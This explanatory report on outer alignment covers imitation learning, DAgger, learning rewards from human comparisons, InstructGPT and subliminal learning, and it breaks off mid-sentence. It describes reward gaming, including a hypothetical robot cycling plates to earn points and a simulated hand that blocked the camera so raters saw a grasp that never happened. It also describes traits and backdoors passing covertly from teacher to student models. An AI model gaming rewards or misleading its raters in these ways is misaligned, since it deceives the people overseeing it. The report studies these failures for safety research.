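# Outer alignment as learning from a teacher: imitation, rewards, inferred preferences and going beyond the teacher's ability

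## What it means to learn an objective from a teacher

Outer alignment is the problem of giving an AI system a training objective that rewards good behaviour. Developers train an AI system by adjusting it in many small steps until it scores well on some numerical measure. If the measure leaves out something that matters, training does not reward the system for getting it right. Such a measure is easy to write down for a board game, but nobody knows how to write one for advising a patient or running an office. Most proposals therefore take the measure from a teacher: a person, a group or another AI system whose actions, judgements or wishes define what counts as doing well. The AI system being trained is called the learner.

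A household robot that clears the table after dinner has a policy, which is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. When there is a dirty plate in front of the robot, the policy might give a 90% probability to picking up the plate and 10% to wiping around it. A reward is a number that scores what the robot did, such as one point for each plate it puts in the dishwasher. The training objective is the quantity that training increases, in this case the average number of points per evening. Reinforcement learning (RL) increases it by trial and error. The robot tries different actions, and the training algorithm makes the ones that led to high totals more probable.

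Outer alignment is the question of whether the robot's owner would be happy with it if it pursued points perfectly. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) puts the question similarly, as whether we would like a model that really tried to optimise the stated objective. Inner alignment is the question of whether training produces such a model. Even if the objective was flawless, a robot that did well in every training kitchen may have learned to put away round white objects, so in a new house it puts away the wall clock. This report is about outer alignment, the choice of objective.

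### Why nobody writes the objective by hand

Giving the robot one point for each plate it puts in the dishwasher is a bad objective, because it can earn points all night by taking plates out and putting them back in. If the designer scores only the final state of the table, the robot does best by taking plates from people who are still eating. A penalty for that needs a definition of "still eating", and the designer also has to account for broken glasses, leftovers that somebody wanted to keep and noise outside the baby's room. Each fix covers a case that the designer thought of, but training can also find ways to score well that nobody thought of.

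The list might be finite for dishes, but it probably isn't for open-ended work, since nobody can state in advance everything that makes a piece of legal advice good. But people can often recognise good advice, and some can give it. Learning from a teacher is an attempt to use those two abilities in place of a complete definition.

In 2016 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano posed this as the reward engineering problem. A learner, A, acts in some environment and leaves behind a transcript τ, a record of the whole episode. An evaluation process turns the transcript into a reward r between 0 and 1, and training makes A better at getting a high r. The evaluation may consult a teacher, H, as often as it needs to. The problem is to compute r from τ, with H's help, so that the policy with the highest expected reward,

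π* = argmax E[r(τ)], taken over all policies,

is also a policy that makes good decisions. Christiano let the evaluation be far too expensive to run in practice and treated the cost as a separate problem. He also assumed, to make the problem feasible, that H is smarter than A.

Christiano gave three basic answers. One is direct supervision, in which H looks at the transcript and estimates how good it is, or says which of two transcripts is better. This works if H knows more than A about what is good. A's best guess at H's verdict is then also its best guess at the truth, so A gains nothing by aiming at the verdict instead. But A knows how it arrived at its action and H may not, so even a clever judge can mistake a copied picture for an original. Christiano suggested letting H see how A computed the action, or training A to explain itself. He also noted that a helpful explanation will sometimes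 lower A's score, so the aims of explaining well and scoring well conflict.

In imitation learning, the teacher H does the task many times, and the learner A is trained to produce transcripts that look the same. A very able teacher makes this harder, because A may be unable to do what H does. A clumsy attempt at an expert's fast method of stacking blocks (Christiano's example) can turn out worse than a slow method that the expert never uses.

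Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) also starts from H's behaviour, but the learner infers a reward function that H is approximately maximising and then trains on that function. One difficulty is that H's behaviour gives little information about situations H never gets into. For example, watching a teacher who always succeeds doesn't show the learner which kind of failure is worse. Christiano was more concerned that an inferred reward function used to score transcripts does the same job as a direct supervisor and has the same blind spots. He thought direct supervision was more promising unless someone could fix this.

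### When the teacher is not smarter

Without Christiano's assumption, the three answers fail in different ways. Under direct supervision, the highest reward goes to whatever H cannot fault, which may no longer be good, and perfect training then makes matters worse. A perfect imitator avoids this problem but is only as good as H, though perhaps faster and cheaper. IRL can surpass H, because a better planner can pursue H's goal better than H can, but it is more sensitive to error. If the owner of the table-clearing robot leaves the wine glasses out every night, a robot that copies her does no harm by leaving them out too. A far more capable system that has wrongly concluded she *wants* them out will act on that mistake in ways she never would.

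A proposal also has to be competitive, meaning that the finished system must be able to do the jobs people want advanced AI for. Hubinger gives this usual argument against settling for imitation and accepting its cap on ability in his overview. He observes that doing nothing is perfectly safe in itself but doesn't help relative to what would have happened anyway. If a capped system can't do what an uncapped one can, somebody will be tempted to build the uncapped one. This claim about incentives could be false in a particular field, but it explains why so much research tries to get past the teacher.

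There are three main ways to try to go beyond the teacher's ability. The first is extrapolation, which continues a trend in what the teacher can show. Given several attempts at a task ranked from worst to best, a learner might work out what improves from one to the next and use that to do better than the best attempt. In a related approach, a strong model trains on labels from a weaker one and becomes more accurate than those labels. Researchers who look for robust preferences hope to infer the teacher's wishes accurately enough that a more able system can safely act on them. This requires separating what the teacher wants from the teacher's mistakes.

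The remaining way is to build a better teacher. Hubinger describes amplification, in which a person answers questions with access to a model M. Developers train M to imitate the person and model together, give the person the improved M, and repeat. The hope is that Christiano's assumption then stays true by construction, because the teacher can always use the latest learner. Hubinger notes that whether the result can solve hard problems depends on whether people can always break a task they can't do into easier parts. Some insights may not be possible to break down this way. Other methods also aim to improve the teacher. Debate has two AIs argue for opposite answers before a judge who could not settle the question alone, and recursive reward modelling uses AI assistants to help people give ratings.

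*Overview of current AI Alignment Approaches* (Carroll, 2018) compared methods by their training signal and scalability, among other things. Roughly the same two criteria distinguish the six options.

| Option | What the teacher supplies | What limits the result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Imitation | Demonstrations of the task | The teacher's skill, and the learner's ability to copy it |
| Direct supervision | Ratings or comparisons of what the learner did | What the teacher is able to notice and judge |
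| Inferred preferences | Behaviour, as evidence of a goal | How much the behaviour reveals about the goal |
| Extrapolation | Demonstrations or labels below the level wanted | Whether the pattern holds beyond the teacher's range |
| Robust preferences | Evidence of wishes, read with a theory of the teacher's mistakes | Whether that theory is right where the teacher has never been |
| A better teacher | Judgements made with AI help | Whether help makes hard questions judgeable, and whether the helpers mislead |

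### Letting the world keep score

Another approach is to do without the teacher. AlphaGo, the program from the AI company DeepMind that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, first learned to predict the moves of strong human players and then improved by playing against itself. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind published the following year, used no human games. It started from random moves, with the result of each game as its only reward, and became stronger than the version that had beaten Lee. Human games had been a useful starting point, but they didn't limit how strong a program could become, because the rules of Go determine the winner however strange the moves look to an expert.

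Parts of mathematics and programming allow something similar. A computer can compare a final answer with the known one, or run a piece of code against a set of tests. With Lean, a programming language for proofs, a computer can check every step. These checks don't get harder to apply as the learner becomes more capable than the people who set them up.

This approach is limited because somebody must first turn the goal into a check. The rules of Go do this completely. Software tests do it only in part, because they cover only what the programmer thought to test, so the problem of the dishwasher points comes back on a smaller scale. Somebody has to judge whether advice was wise or an explanation was clear, because there is no other check.

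This boundary may be moving. Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, an investor's write-up of an interview about the mathematical olympiad, attributes progress on "hard-to-verify tasks" to reinforcement learning and more computing time per problem. The write-up is promotional, so this claim deserves some caution. Even if it is right, a person or another model has to score any work that no program can check, and that scorer is again a teacher.

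### 722 manuscripts

In mathematics, the limit of the teacher's ability is now a practical concern. In February 2026, OpenAI ran an internal model on the ten research-level problems in the First Proof challenge. *Our First Proof submissions* (OpenAI, 2026) warns that correctness in such work is hard to establish without expert review. With only ten problems, experts could still provide that review. In May, an OpenAI model disproved a long-standing conjecture about how many pairs of points can lie exactly one unit apart. According to OpenAI, outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper to explain it.

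On 6 October, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a much larger set of results from an unreleased model, with 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results. They came from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, and most results took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing each. Many had Lean proofs, and OpenAI said that some of those without could contain errors. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that about 42% of the main results were formalised.

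Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) traced the withdrawals to a sign error that invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on. The blogger thezvi noted in *New Math from OpenAI* that the three came from a cluster without Lean proofs. OpenAI revised 14 more manuscripts to repair proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*.

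Three withdrawals out of 722 is few, but a count from the first days mostly reflects where people happened to look. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to prove correct or fixable. In remarks relayed by Infobae, he also expected some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones, and he worried about the more than half that no computer has checked. Only a human expert can judge those, and the expert needs far longer than the model did and may not manage it at all. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague could not understand the manuscript on one of his own favourite problems. None of this shows how OpenAI trained the model. But a developer who wanted to reward it for correct proofs in ordinary mathematical prose would need an H to judge them, and H would no longer be smarter than the model.

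Longer proofs are harder to check. On 26 October OpenAI claimed a 1,147-page proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, rests on sound mathematics. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a committee of five physicists is holding the proof back until it is convinced that the proof is correct.

Machine checking can also miss a mismatch between a formal proof and the written argument it accompanies, as an earlier result in the same article shows. In September OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid motion, together with a Lean proof. The computer had confirmed that each step of the Lean proof followed from the last, but a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge compared the code with the written argument and found that the two do not correspond. Hansen thinks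 the code does contain a solution, so the mismatch is unlikely to be fatal, and OpenAI says that its models may have found two different proofs.

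## Copying the teacher: from driving games to language models

The simplest form of imitation is behaviour cloning, which uses supervised learning to train the learner to predict what the teacher does in each situation.

In a kart-racing game, a person drives a few laps while a computer saves the screen image and the joystick position several times a second. This produces thousands of pairs, each containing a situation and the teacher's action in it. A training algorithm then adjusts the learner's policy to predict the joystick position from the image as closely as it can, much as an algorithm might learn to name the animal in a photograph. After training, the policy takes over from the person and steers using its own predictions.

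Driving differs from labelling photographs in this final step. A wrong guess about one photograph doesn't affect which photograph comes next, but a kart that steers a little too far left will be too far left in the next image. If the teacher never drove there, the learner has no example of what to do, so its next guess will probably be worse and take the kart further off course. Researchers use "covariate shift" for the mismatch between the situations the teacher met and those the learner meets, and "compounding error" for the build-up of mistakes that follows.

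### What one slip costs

Let T be the number of steps in the task, also called the horizon, and let ε be the probability that the learner's action differs from the teacher's in a situation taken from the teacher's own runs. Each step costs between 0 and 1, and J is the expected total cost of a run. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, start from a known bound for cloning:

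J(learner) ≤ J(teacher) + T²ε.

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) gives an informal argument for the square. Suppose the learner makes a mistake with probability ε at each step and never recovers from its first one. The first mistake comes at step t with probability ε(1−ε)^(t−1), and the learner then loses that step and all later ones, T−t+1 in total. The average loss is the sum of these losses weighted by their probabilities.

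With an error rate of 0.001 over 1,000 steps, a learner that never recovers from an error loses about 368 steps on average. A learner that recovers right away loses only the step on which each error happens, for an average of 1,000 × 0.001, or one step. Both are 99.9% accurate and differ only in whether they can recover. In shorter runs, the loss for the learner that never recovers grows roughly with the square of the length. At the same error rate, it loses about 4.9 steps out of 100 and about 18.8 out of 200, nearly four times as many. The growth slows in longer runs because a learner can't lose more steps than the run contains.

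### Labelling the learner's own situations

DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, is Ross and colleagues' method for collecting the missing examples. It first trains a policy by ordinary cloning on the teacher's runs. Then the learner drives, and the teacher records how he or she would have steered for each image the learner sees. In the simplest version, only the learner controls the kart, even when it makes mistakes. The algorithm adds the new pairs of images and steering choices to the existing data, trains a new policy on all of it and repeats the process. At the end, it keeps the policy that did best in validation.

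Ross and colleagues proved that after enough rounds one of the policies satisfies

J(learner) ≤ J(teacher) + uTε + a constant.

Here ε is the error rate on situations that the learner reaches, so it differs from the ε in the bound for cloning and may be larger. The new quantity u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the teacher takes over straight afterwards. A good driver can bring a kart back from the edge of the road in a few steps, so u is small there and the loss grows in proportion to T. But u can be large when a mistake can't be undone, such as when a robot drops a wine glass. In the worst case u is as large as T, and DAgger's bound is no better than the one for cloning.

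The kart experiment used a simple policy, a weighted sum of the pixel colours in a 25-by-19 image, which updated the steering five times a second. The track floats in space, so the kart can fall off anywhere, and the game puts it back in the middle when it does. Ross and colleagues counted falls per lap. Training the cloned policy on more of the human driver's laps did not reduce falls, because the laps were similar and hardly ever showed how to recover from a mistake. DAgger collected one lap per round, about 1,000 pairs. Its kart almost never fell after five rounds and never fell after 15. With SMILe, an earlier iterative method that chooses at random among several policies as it drives, the kart still fell about twice a lap after 20 rounds.

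In Super Mario Bros. the teacher was a planning program that could read the game's internal state and simulate the result of each button press. It always jumped over obstacles from a good distance, so when the cloned player was right up against an obstacle, it had no example of how to get over it and often stayed there. DAgger's player got stuck in the same places in early rounds, but the planner labelled those situations too, and later policies got past the obstacles. The best version travelled 3,030 units on average in stages about 4,200 to 4,300 units long, still well short of the end.

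The gain was smaller in a handwriting task, where the policy read a word letter by letter and its actions affected only one of its inputs, its previous guess. Cloning got 83.6% of the characters right and DAgger got 85.5%.

DAgger needs a teacher who stays available throughout training and can say what to do in situations the learner has got into. This is easy for a program but tiring for a person. Rajaraman and colleagues also proved that on some tasks, no method can avoid error that grows with the square of the task's length, even if the learner can question the teacher during training. After training, the learner can still reach situations that never came up, where it has no information about what the teacher would do or where its own actions lead.

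### A correction to the square

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that cloning does better on long tasks than these bounds suggest. The bound for cloning keeps ε fixed as T grows, but longer tasks also come with longer demonstrations, and a learner that sees more steps per run might make fewer errors per step. Earlier analyses could not account for this, partly because they counted errors one step at a time.

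Foster and colleagues used log loss. The policy gives a probability p to the action the teacher took, and the loss for that step is log(1/p). Adding these losses over a run gives the log of one over the product of the probabilities, so minimising the total makes the teacher's *whole run* as probable as possible. This let them put an upper limit on the share of runs that contain any slip. With n demonstrations, the limit falls in proportion to 1/n, however long the runs are.

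Suppose there are enough demonstrations that one run in 100 contains a slip. Even if a slip ruins the entire run, the learner loses at most 1% of the steps on average, which is 10 out of 1,000 or 20 out of 2,000. The loss is linear in T without any help from the teacher during training. (In the worked example above, with ε held at 0.001, about 63% of the runs of 1,000 steps contain a slip.)

The formal result is that, with probability at least 1−δ, the learner's expected reward falls short of the teacher's by at most

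8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n,

where R is the largest total reward a run can earn and |Π| is the number of policies the learner can choose from. If each step is worth up to one point, R equals T. If a run earns a single point for success at the end, R is 1 and the length of the task drops out.

This needs three assumptions:

- The teacher is deterministic, which means that it always takes the same action in the same situation.
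- The learner uses shared parameters, such as one neural network for every step. With a separate policy for each step, log|Π| itself grows with T and the square comes back.
- The learner can represent the teacher, so that some setting of its parameters reproduces the teacher's policy exactly.

The last assumption matters most in practice. Foster and colleagues satisfied this assumption in their experiments by using a trained network as the teacher and giving the learner the same architecture. In a walking simulation and an Atari game, longer runs then caused no significant increase in loss, with rewards scaled so that length itself made no difference. In a task of closing brackets in the right order, the loss did grow with length. They explain that longer sequences need a more complex teacher, which is harder to represent.

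| Case | Limit on the extra loss over T steps |
| --- | --- |
| Cloning with a fixed error rate ε | grows as εT² |
| DAgger, when mistakes are recoverable | grows as εT |
| Log-loss cloning under the three assumptions | grows as T/n |
| The same, but with a teacher who acts partly at random | grows as T/√n |

With a random teacher, the number of demonstrations needed to keep the total loss below a fixed amount can grow as T². If the learner can't represent the teacher, the result depends on how we measure the mismatch. The usual measure is the share of steps on which even the best policy available to the learner differs from the teacher. When the mismatch is measured this way, the total loss from plain cloning can grow as T².

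So the correction doesn't contradict the kart results, because a weighted sum of pixel colours almost certainly can't reproduce a person's steering. In Mario, the teacher could see parts of the game that the learner couldn't. Foster and colleagues also proved that, under their assumptions, no method that questions the teacher during training can improve on log-loss cloning in every case. But they constructed cases in which questioning the teacher helps a great deal, for example when the teacher's first move is very hard to copy and a bad first move is easy to fix on the next step.

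### Language models

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The text so far is the situation, the next token is the action, and the length of the answer is the horizon. In supervised fine-tuning, people or stronger models write good answers to prompts, and training raises the probability the model gives each next token in those answers. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes this as behaviour cloning and gives the same log loss. If the model gives the writer's next token a probability of 0.2, the loss on that token is log(1/0.2), or about 1.6. If training raises the probability to 0.5, the loss falls to about 0.7.

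Fine-tuning on demonstrations is a good way to teach form. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons on training language models, reports that a few thousand examples are enough to teach a model their format and phrasing. The search agent it describes needed this stage before it produced any output well-formed enough to grade in reinforcement learning. OpenAI's InstructGPT also began with fine-tuning on demonstrations and then learned from rewards.

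The assumption of shared parameters holds because one network produces every token. The other assumptions are doubtful. Human writers are not deterministic, since most sentences have several good continuations, and a small model can't represent everything that a larger one does.

Compounding error is most visible when a language model acts as an agent, using tools over many turns. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) reports that, as a run goes on, such agents drift further from the situations the teacher encountered. It proposes a remedy based on DAgger's idea, in which the student starts the task and the expert model takes over partway through and finishes it. This gives the student examples of how to continue from its own mistakes.

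*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) returns to DAgger more directly. The student and the teacher take turns acting within a run, and the student learns from labels the teacher supplies. In tests on software-engineering agents with about 4 and 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), the method produced consistent gains on tasks held out from training. It makes sense that students this small benefit from a method that doesn't require them to be able to copy the teacher exactly.

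### Why copying looks safe

Imitation trains a system to behave as a person would. Nobody demonstrates taking clean plates out of the dishwasher to put them back in, so cloning doesn't train the table-clearing robot to do it. The robot also has no score it could raise by finding something its owner failed to think of. And the developer can look through the demonstrations before training and remove anything objectionable.

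This argument applies when training has fully achieved the objective. A cloned Mario that stands against an obstacle does something its teacher never did, because the learner has copied the teacher only in the situations it was shown. The safety of imitation therefore depends on how closely the learner matches the teacher in the situations it actually reaches, which the bounds also address.

A less able learner may be unable to copy its teacher closely. In Christiano's block-stacking example, the teacher's tower stays up 99% of the time, but the learner's tower always collapses when it stacks quickly. Stacking slowly would work, but it looks nothing like the demonstrations, while a collapse resembles 1% of them. An imitation objective can therefore give the failure a better score than the success.

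The teacher could demonstrate a slower method, but finding one that suits the learner may be harder than doing the task. Christiano suggested "meeting halfway", where a second model learns to tell the teacher's behaviour from the learner's, and the teacher uses that model's output to act more like the learner. He wasn't confident it would work.

Language models show a similar problem. Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, found that models with 3 billion parameters or fewer do not consistently benefit from copying long chains of reasoning or larger models. They learned better from a mixture of long and short examples, or of examples from larger and smaller teachers, than from either kind alone. One likely cause, described in *From Solver Trajectories to Teaching Trajectories* (2026), is that developers train advanced reasoning models to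 solve problems, and a correct solution can be hard to learn from.

A learner that copies well also copies mistakes, because log loss treats the teacher's good and bad actions the same. If a doctor forgets to ask about allergies in 5% of the recorded consultations, the policy with the lowest loss also omits the question in 5% of consultations. Developers can delete the bad examples, but someone has to recognise them first, and imitation was attractive partly because it seemed not to require anyone to judge the teacher's actions.

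When a learner is trained to imitate a teacher, its expected loss goes up wherever it departs from what the teacher would do, even for the better. The objective therefore caps the learner at the teacher's level. *What Broke & Why* goes too far in treating this cap as a limit on how good the trained model can become, because one chess model plays better than the people whose games it copied.

### Traits that the demonstrations don't show

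Checking the demonstrations is a weaker safeguard than it seems when the teacher is itself a model. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning, in which a student picks up a trait of its teacher from data unrelated to the trait. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. A teacher model instructed to love cats continues lists of three-digit numbers. A filter removes every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators. A student model trains on the remaining lists, without seeing the instruction, and then answers questions such as what its favourite animal is. Its answers sometimes show the same preference for cats.

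The training objective was only to predict numbers, which a student can do equally well whether or not its answers favour cats. The demonstrations were harmless and the student learned them, but training also changed its behaviour on a subject they didn't cover.

Cloud and colleagues found that the transfer depended on teacher and student starting from the same network, called the base model. Roughly, their explanation is that if a developer makes the teacher by slightly changing a network's weights, and the student starts from the original network, then each training step that brings the student's outputs closer to the teacher's also tends to move its weights towards the teacher's. There is no reason to expect this when the two networks' weights are unrelated.

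*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) supports the condition. In that study, OLMo and Qwen, two models from different families, each trained on numbers the other had generated. Preferences for cats, dogs and tigers did not clearly pass between them. The largest rise was for dogs, from 11.9% of answers to 13.2%, and some preferences fell.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that a shared base isn't strictly necessary, though it seems to make the effect that Cloud and colleagues described much stronger. They mainly used small models (160 million parameters) and compared each student with controls trained on numbers from a teacher without the preference. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students named the animal with a higher probability than any control did, and the median increase among those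 students was 35 percentage points. When the starting weights and the order of the training data both differed, 19% did, and their median increase was less than one point.

Researchers also disagree about how robust the effect is. LoRA is a low-compute form of fine-tuning that keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. Nief and colleagues found that the transfer was strongest at intermediate sizes of this addition and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the wording around the question. One student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when the instructions at the start of the conversation matched those in training, but in only 13% when there were no instructions, compared with 9% before training. However, Tang and colleagues did get transfer when they trained all the weights of a small model. The two groups used different models and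 training settings, so it isn't clear yet how far either result extends.

The effect extends beyond favourite animals. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that unrelated data raised a student's accuracy at counting letters from 27.3% to as much as 59.8%, though the student remained less accurate than its teacher. Backdoors, hidden behaviours set off by a particular trigger, can pass to a student in the same way.

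A model can also pass on a trait through scores. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the student trained only on its own outputs, and a judge model gave each output a single score. The judge's hidden trait could reach the student even though the student never saw any text the judge wrote.

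## Rewards from the teacher's comparisons: the simulated backflip

Hopper is a simulated robot with one jointed leg. Behaviour cloning is a poor way to teach it a backflip, because no person has a body like that or knows how hard to drive each joint at each moment. But almost anyone who watches two short videos of Hopper can tell which looks more like a backflip. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained Hopper on such judgements. After about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time, Hopper could do repeated backflips, landing upright each time.

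This is direct supervision from Christiano's reward engineering problem, with a teacher who says which of two transcripts is better. In 2016 he set aside the effort of asking the teacher. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that Hopper practised for about 70 hours of simulated time. A teacher wouldn't want to watch all of it, so the 2017 method uses a reward model, a learned function that predicts how highly the teacher would rate a piece of behaviour. The teacher answers a few hundred questions and the reward model scores everything else.

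### The loop

Three processes run at the same time. In the first, the policy controls the robot, at first more or less at random, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to collect more of the reward predicted by a reward model. In the second, a program cuts clips of one to two seconds from the robot's recent behaviour and shows them to a person in pairs. The person picks the better clip, says they are equally good or clicks "can't tell". In the third, supervised learning keeps refitting the reward model to the person's answers.

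Early in training, Hopper mostly falls over. Suppose it tips backwards in one clip and forwards in the other. The person picks the backward fall, and after a few such answers the reward model gives backward rotation a higher score. Reinforcement learning then makes backward rotation more common, so later pairs might show half a flip in one clip and a full flip with a bad landing in the other. The person only has to choose between Hopper's current attempts and never has to describe a backflip.

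The program is also designed to choose useful pairs for the teacher to compare. It trains three reward models on different random samples of the answers, draws ten candidate pairs for every pair it will show, and picks the ones on which the three models' predictions differ most. This difference is a rough measure of uncertainty, and in some tasks choosing pairs this way did worse than choosing them at random.

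### From choices to a reward

To fit a reward to choices, Christiano and colleagues needed a rule that connects the two. They used the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning pairwise comparisons into scores. Let R(A) be the predicted reward summed over all the steps of clip A. Then the probability that the person prefers A to B is

P(A over B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))).

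If the predicted rewards are 2 for A and 1 for B, this gives 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 73%. Rewards of 102 and 101 also give 73%, because only the difference matters. Equal rewards give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Similarly, the gap between two chess players' Elo ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

The loss for one comparison is

−[μ · log P(A over B) + (1 − μ) · log P(B over A)],

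where μ is 1 if the person chose A, 0 if the person chose B and ½ for a tie. The program discards pairs that the person could not compare. This is the log loss from behaviour cloning, applied to the teacher's verdicts instead of the teacher's actions. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the person chose A, as the model expected, and 1.31 if the person chose B. Training adds up the losses over the stored comparisons and adjusts the reward model to reduce the total. A surprising answer therefore pushes the two scores further than an expected one does.

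People also sometimes click the wrong button, even when one clip is obviously better. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that 10% of answers are random. This lowers the 73% to about 71%. The predicted chance that the better clip wins also never exceeds 95%, however much better it is, so a single wrong click can't distort the rewards very much.

People found it much easier to be consistent when comparing clips than when scoring them out of ten, although scores would avoid the need for this formula. On the robot tasks, a reward model fitted to comparisons also worked much better than one fitted to exact scores, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much.

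### Tests against a known reward

It's hard to measure how good a backflip is, so most of the experiments used tasks that already had a reward function. The researchers hid the true reward from the learner, trained it on comparisons and then used the true reward to grade the result. In Atari games they blanked out the score on the screen. They also ran versions in which a program made every comparison by choosing the clip with the higher true reward, which shows what the method can do when the teacher never makes a mistake.

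On eight simulated robot tasks, training on 700 comparisons came close to matching ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward. With 1,400 of the program's error-free answers, the method did slightly better than training on the true reward. This may be because a learned reward also gives credit to behaviour that usually comes just before success, so the learner gets useful signals earlier. Human answers ranged from half as efficient as the program's to equally efficient, except on a task with a four-legged robot called Ant. There, people did better than the program, apparently because their instructions told them to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright.

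The seven Atari games were harder, and people answered 5,500 questions per game. With 3,300 answers from the error-free program, the learner matched or nearly matched true-reward training on BeamRider and Pong. On Space Invaders and Breakout it improved a lot but never reached that level. In the driving game Enduro, learning from human feedback beat the same reinforcement learning algorithm trained on the game's score. A beginner rarely overtakes anyone by chance, so the score gives it almost nothing to learn from, whereas people rewarded any progress towards overtaking. In Qbert, the learner trained on human feedback never got past the first level.

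The human results come from a single run per task, while the results for the other conditions are averages of three to five runs, so small differences between them mean little. Christiano and colleagues estimated that giving 5,000 answers for an Atari game takes a person about five hours, which would cost $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for the computing.

There was no true reward for the backflip to compare with. OpenAI's researchers spent two hours writing a reward function by hand, which multiplies backward roll by a factor that includes height. It also produced a backflip, but they found it much less elegant than the one learned from human feedback. They are not neutral judges, since they had given that feedback themselves.

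### Pong without scoring

In one variant, Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start and did not update the reward model after that. In Pong, the learner then sometimes learned to avoid losing points but made no attempt to score, so the rallies went on almost without end.

The error-free program supplied the answers in this test, so bad judgement by the teacher can't explain the result. The problem was that the clips it compared came from early in training. A beginner at Pong loses many points and wins few, so these clips probably contain plenty of evidence that losing a point is bad but little about the value of winning one. The reward model captured only part of the true reward, and the policy maximised that part.

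Like the cloned karts, the learner had reached situations that the teacher's data didn't cover. The remedy, as in DAgger, is to keep asking the teacher about whatever the learner is doing now.

### Judging is easier than doing

The 2017 experiments rely on people's ability to judge behavior they couldn't produce themselves, as a diner can tell which of two soups tastes better without being able to cook either. Christiano and colleagues told the Atari contractors to play each game for five minutes before comparing clips, and then to choose the clip "in which better things happen". After five minutes of Space Invaders, a contractor knows that shooting an enemy ship is better than being shot, even though they won't yet be good at the game.

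The rater judges only a second or two of behavior at a time, and reinforcement learning finds the earlier moves that make good results more frequent. In Pong, the rater only has to see that the ball went past the opponent's paddle. The policy learns where to put its own paddle beforehand through trial and error, with far more attempts than a person could make. OpenAI reported strong and sometimes superhuman play in many of the environments.

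Behaviour cloning can't reward this kind of improvement, because its objective caps the learner at the teacher's level. A reward model doesn't score how closely the learner's play resembles the teacher's, so a better move gets a higher reward as long as the teacher would recognise the result as better. The learner can therefore surpass the teacher, but only as far as the teacher can evaluate the results.

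That cap already shows in small ways in the 2017 results. The method may have failed at Qbert partly because short clips of the game are confusing to watch. The standard versions of the robot tasks also penalise large torques, meaning hard twisting forces at the joints. A person watching a video can't see torque, so the researchers deleted that penalty from the true reward before comparing results. This was reasonable for a test of the method, but it means that comparisons matched the true reward only after the researchers had removed everything the rater couldn't see. An engineer who cares about worn-out joints would have to convey that in some other way.

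### The hand in front of the camera

In a clearer example from OpenAI's post, people compared videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object. The policy instead learned to hold the hand between the camera and the object. On a flat screen this looked like a grasp, and the raters approved.

Unlike in Pong, the reward model correctly predicted what the raters would prefer. The policy correctly maximised that prediction. The error was in the raters' view of the scene. More comparisons would have fixed the Pong player's behaviour, but here, more from the same camera would only have confirmed the raters' mistaken impression that the hand was doing well. The policy didn't need any notion of deceiving anyone. Attempts that happened to look like grasping got higher scores, so training made them more frequent.

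The researchers fixed it by adding thick white lines to the picture to make depth easier to judge. This worked because they knew what a grasp is and could find out that none had happened. In Christiano's terms, H was still smarter than A, and only the viewing conditions were poor. When the work is a long proof or a large program, nobody may know how to make its mistakes easier to see.

### InstructGPT

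Reinforcement learning against a reward model fitted to human judgements is now known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). After earlier work on summarising text, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied it to the wide range of requests that customers sent to OpenAI's models. They started with GPT-3, which was trained to predict the next token of internet text. Given a question, such a model may answer it or may continue with more questions, as web pages often do. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors as labellers and trained models called InstructGPT in three stages.

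| Stage | What the labellers supplied | Prompts | What training produced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Written answers | About 13,000 | A model that imitates the labellers |
| Reward modelling | Rankings of 4 to 9 answers by the model | 33,000 | A function that scores any answer |
| Reinforcement learning | Nothing new | 31,000 | The final policy |

Ranking is an efficient way to collect comparisons, because ranking four answers gives 6 pairs and ranking nine gives 36. The loss is again the Bradley-Terry loss, applied to whole answers instead of clips. The reward model had 6 billion parameters even when the policy had 175 billion, because larger reward models could be unstable in training.

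In the last stage the model writes an answer y to a prompt x and receives

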